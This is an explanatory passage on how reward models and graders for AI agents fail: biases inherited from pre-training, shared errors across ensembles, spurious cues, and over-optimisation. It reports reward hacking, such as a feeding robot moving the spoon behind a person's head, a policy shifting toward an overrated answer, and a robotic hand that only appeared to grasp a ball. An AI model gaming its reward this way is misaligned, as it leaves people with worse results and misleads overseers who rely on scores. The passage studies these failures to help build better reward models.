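A programmatic check inspects the result itself, for example by running the repaired code, opening the saved spreadsheet or querying the restaurant's list of bookings. It gives the same answer every time, and a confident summary by the agent doesn't affect it. But somebody has to write a check for every task, and the check may be stricter than the task requires. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit of the scripts that mark OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The audit found no failed runs among those the scripts had accepted, but among those the scripts had rejected, one annotator found 37 successful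 runs and another found 35. In one, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg" when the script allowed only names such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In another, the agent had put a new column in position D, and the script checked only column C.

Unit tests have similar problems. Shum and colleagues note that tests from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the problem the agent had to solve. Tests can also miss errors if they don't cover enough of the program's behaviour. They also give every passing run the same score, which *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes as wasteful because each run takes many calls to a model and its tools.

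A programmatic check is better when success is a definite fact about the final state, such as a file's size or the date of a booking, especially when an agent will train on the result for a long time. A learned grader is more useful when many results would be acceptable, when nobody has written a check, or when the agent's conduct matters as well as the result. *ScopeBench* (2026), for example, uses a model to judge whether agents stayed within the limits they were given. The model agreed with the human annotators on 67 of the 68 runs where all five gave the same verdict. Most of its false alarms were on runs where the annotators disagreed.

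Builders can also combine the two, as Shum and colleagues did in training. If a check's acceptances are reliable but its rejections are not, as in the OSWorld audit, a grader could review only the rejected runs. The grader would still need supervision. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately labelled whether the agent, the check or the task was at fault in 150 runs. They disagreed on 74, and people had to review all of those.

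## What errors and values come along with the pre-trained network?

Pre-training gives a reward model useful knowledge, along with biases that nobody chose. Preference labels weaken these biases but don't reliably remove them, and can introduce errors of their own. Heavy training on the reward model's scores then tends to push a policy toward behaviour that the reward model overrates.

### Love or freedom

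A reward model outputs only scores, but researchers can find its highest-scoring answers to a question by pairing the question with every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary and scoring each pair. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues did this with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

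To see whether this was a general pattern, they compared ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To save computation, they scored only nouns from a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two broad kinds of value. These are *agency*, which covers individual goals with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and *communion*, which covers relationships with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

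When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The averages of the two groups were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

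The Llama-based models' preference for agency is only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among the ten top-scoring words, the Llama-based models had an average of 2.3 agency words and 3.7 communion words, while the Gemma-based models had no agency words and five communion words.

A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less clear results. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the question was about the worst thing, so these three results may partly reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

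The comparison also confounds model family with size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights, and no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. Further tests were needed to show that the base model was responsible.

### Reading a reward out of two language models

Christian and colleagues first looked at language models that had never been trained as reward models. They measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each noun as an answer, and found the same split between agency and communion. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and base versions, so it was there before any fine-tuning on instructions or preferences.

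They then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. If training penalises a policy for drifting from its starting point $\pi_0$, with penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Solving for the reward gives the log-ratio formula behind POLAR. The formula works for almost any two language models. For example, it gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, even though Llama wasn't made that way. If Gemma answers "freedom" with probability 0.1 and Llama with probability 0.4, the implicit reward for "freedom" is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ when $\beta = 1$. If the probabilities for "love" are reversed, its reward is −1.39.

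Christian and colleagues multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities to give likely words more weight. "Freedom" scores $0.25 \times 1.39 \approx 0.35$. A junk word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, but its weighted score is almost zero. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". Those ten words had the highest weighted scores.

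On the implicit reward that leads from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion. The gap usually grew with the size of either model, so choosing a larger model from the same family is unlikely to remove it. These tests trace the bias to the base models but don't identify what in their pre-training produced it.

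### How much the labels change

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings, to measure how much of the difference preference labels could remove. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training. The rankings then stabilised, and the remaining gap didn't close.

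The gap between Llama and Gemma on these two kinds of value shrank as the training sets grew, and the choice between two data sources had little effect on its size. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B had an even stronger communion bias than the Gemma-based one. Its gap didn't narrow during training on the Skywork pairs and may have widened. A gap remained even in the largest run, which used 106,000 pairs.

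Some reward models from another group still showed a large difference between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had kept the original word-prediction layer and added a loss term that preserves the network's ability to generate text, which may have preserved the bias too. The controlled runs also used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen. Nobody has yet shown whether updating every weight would remove more of the bias.

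All these measurements use one-word answers, but the reward models in most of this work score long ones. A leaning towards "freedom" or "love" should hardly matter in the restaurant example, where a good grader has to notice that the booking is for Thursday. It could matter more when someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad or stay near their parents. Christian and colleagues cite earlier searches for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens, which showed similar patterns, but even nine tokens is much shorter than a full conversation. They also didn't train policies on these reward models, so the effect on an agent's behaviour is only inferred from the scores.

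### Five reward models with the same mistake

Averaging the scores of several reward models, called an *ensemble*, can reduce the effect of one model's unwanted biases. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 9, of which 4 comes from a part shared by all the models and 5 from a part individual to each. Averaging five models cuts the individual part to 1 and the total to 5, but adding more models can't bring the total below 4.

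Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much of the shared part comes from pre-training. They pre-trained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and which part of the data the network saw. They then fine-tuned each network into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size.

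The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more, but they also shared more mistakes. When one model picked an answer, others from the same run tended to overrate it too, while models from different runs gave it significantly lower scores.

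Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models with 3 billion weights, singly and in ensembles, to choose the best of many summaries from a policy. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pre-training run, and 90% with five from different runs. Policies trained with reinforcement learning were also least likely to get worse with ensembles from different pre-training runs.

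Even these ensembles missed some flaws in the policy's outputs. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them short and led them to leave out numbers. All five ensemble members rewarded these changes, because they had learned similar rules from the labels and applied them in the same way to texts unlike any in the training data.

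Five models fine-tuned from the same downloaded checkpoint form the weaker kind of ensemble, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, but their multiple scoring heads or sets of adapters also share one pre-trained network.

Reward models from different families should differ more, but they may still share the bias that matters. For example, combining a Llama-based model with a Gemma-based one might partly cancel their leanings on agency and communion, but Gemma and Qwen both lean towards communion. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also cites evidence that using different architectures or providers doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found shared errors in ordinary language models. Models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same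 wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 chose the right answer.

### Cues that happen to fit the labels

Reward models can also share an error because the training data make it look correct. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* with three simulated robots. One reaches for a target, one feeds a person with a spoon, and one scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a program labelled 52,326 pairs of attempts according to the true reward. The resulting reward models were accurate on new pairs, but most of the policies trained with those models did badly.

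| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. Moving further along that line was a good sign throughout the data, so the reward model learned to reward this movement instead of closeness to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reward model gave this policy a score of 277 and gave 124 to a policy that fed the person properly, so the fault was in the reward, not in the policy's training.

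The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recordings, faster arm movement had been slightly correlated with a high reward, and spinning moved the arm far faster than anything recorded. The robot did much better when Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds. Leaving out relevant inputs also hurt performance. The policy trained with the feeding reward model succeeded 97% of the time when the model's inputs included food particles. Without them, the robot spilled the food and succeeded only 4% of the time.

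These reward models scored one step at a time and started from random weights, so neither pre-training nor a long input caused the confusion. But a longer input contains more cues that a reward model could learn. Suppose every cue is a yes-or-no feature with no connection to quality. Each cue then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all the labels in ten comparisons. With ten such cues, the chance that at least one matches all the labels is about 1%. With 1,000 cues, drawn from every step of a long trajectory, it is about 62%. Ten more comparisons would reduce that chance to about 0.1%.

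More labels of the same kind don't help when the correlation is built into the data, as with the spoon. Whole trajectories contain many such correlations. For example, if successful cleaning robots usually finish early, a reward model that reads the full attempt can learn to reward short attempts, and a policy can then get a high reward by stopping immediately. Robometer removes one such cue by giving both videos in a pair the same number of frames.

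Reward models can also fail to combine information across steps. In Tien and colleagues' scratching task, the robot had to touch the itch and then move its point of contact by some minimum distance, so the reward depended on both the previous and current steps. The reward model received all this information but didn't learn to combine it, even with more data and a larger network. The policy improved drastically when they added an input recording whether a scratch had occurred. A larger pre-trained network might infer this from the trajectory, but they didn't test one.

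*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) points out that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

### What happens when a policy trains hard on the score

An error that is rare in the training data can become common once a policy trains on the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers to a prompt. At first, the policy gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2%. The three answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. If only the third answer has this feature, at full strength, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the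 worst answer gets the highest reward.

The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look reliable in a test on typical answers. The table, calculated with the earlier formula for the best policy, shows what happens as training weakens the drift penalty $\beta$.

| Training | Share of the third answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
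| $\beta = 0.1$ | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training improves true quality because the policy mostly moves from the second answer to the first. With more training, the policy shifts to the overrated answer, and quality drops below its starting level while the reward keeps rising. This is called *over-optimisation*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this curve. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human labellers. It labelled the data used to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which they used either to choose the best of $n$ answers or to train a policy by reinforcement learning. They took the gold model's score as the true quality of the resulting answers.

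They described the results in terms of drift. The KL divergence measures how far a policy's probabilities have moved from those of its starting point, and $d$ is its square root. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss; this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength above. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, choosing the best of $n$ answers works best at $d = \alpha / (2\beta) = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

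Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike the training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops working. They do so because ordinary noise would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy score is real on average. The shared errors in the T5 ensembles fit Gao and colleagues' explanation.

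*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the curves for DPO and similar methods, even though these methods train no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline can begin before such a method has finished its first pass through the data.

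Written criteria don't prevent it either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on rewards from a checklist for medical answers. Its score on a separate, harder medical test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and had fallen by step 600, although the training measure had risen to 72%. On science questions, the separate test score fell 22 points from its peak.

Researchers disagree about whether the rise and fall is inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes it as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among sampled answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward can lead to different patterns, and cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that also found steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The effect of the errors depends on whether they favour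 behaviour that training can reach. A reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer, for example, is inaccurate but harmless, because it ranks the answers correctly.

### More labels and a different base

More labels reduce over-optimisation, but with diminishing returns. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making one.

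Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion weights supplied the labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the gain over the starting policy can grow only roughly as

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}},$$

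where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ isn't the limit, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by only about 25%.

The measured peaks closely fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when random noise had flipped a third of the labels. But for the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well. The mathematical model assigns each answer an independent reward, so a label for one answer gives no information about another that wasn't compared. Real reward models can generalise between similar answers, which is the main reason for using pre-training.

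The variety of the training data can matter more than the quantity. Another 50,000 feeding attempts with the spoon in front of the face would repeat the misleading pattern, but a few hundred with the spoon behind the head could correct it. Tien and colleagues also found that label errors could ruin a policy even when the reward model's accuracy stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

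Changing the base model can also help. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models reached higher gold scores and lost less to over-optimisation. But a larger base isn't neutral, since the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" usually grew with size. None of the three families that Christian and colleagues trained is a neutral reference point, and their method shows only how the families differ. A developer can still use one-word answers as a quick check before choosing between families.

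### Limiting drift and asking again

A limit on drift stops the policy before it gets far into the region where the reward model is wrong. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the limit on KL divergence in line with $\log(pM)$. Choosing the best of $n$ answers has a divergence of about $\log n - 1$ for large $n$, so ten times as many labels would justify choosing among ten times as many answers. They tested best-of-$n$ selection and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, but didn't train a policy.

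Limiting how far the policy drifts from its starting point doesn't correct the reward model's errors. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a drift penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models improved the result at a given distance, so ensembles and a drift penalty complement each other.

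Tien and colleagues penalised their robots for behaviour outside the range of the reward model's training data. This made performance worse, because the penalty relied on another learned network, whose errors the policy could also exploit. Such penalties therefore need testing on the actual task.

Fresh labels address the problem more directly. Once the policy starts moving the spoon behind the head, people can judge those attempts, and a new reward model can learn from them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of dividing training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model. The final score should rise by

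$$\beta d \log k.$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, $\beta$ at 0.2 and a total distance of 10, four rounds would raise the gold score from about 5.4 to 8.2. This result was calculated, not measured, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last. Tien and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of collecting labels during training, but they say only that it may alleviate the problem.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* adapts the reward model to the policy's internal representations as they change during training. In one case, a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy's representations of eight over-optimised answers differed clearly from those of eight normal ones. This suggests that the representations could serve as a warning of over-optimisation, though 16 answers are a small sample.

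None of this corrects mistakes that the labellers keep making. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the labellers can't see the gap between the fingers and the ball, they will reward the same behaviour in a new round of labelling.
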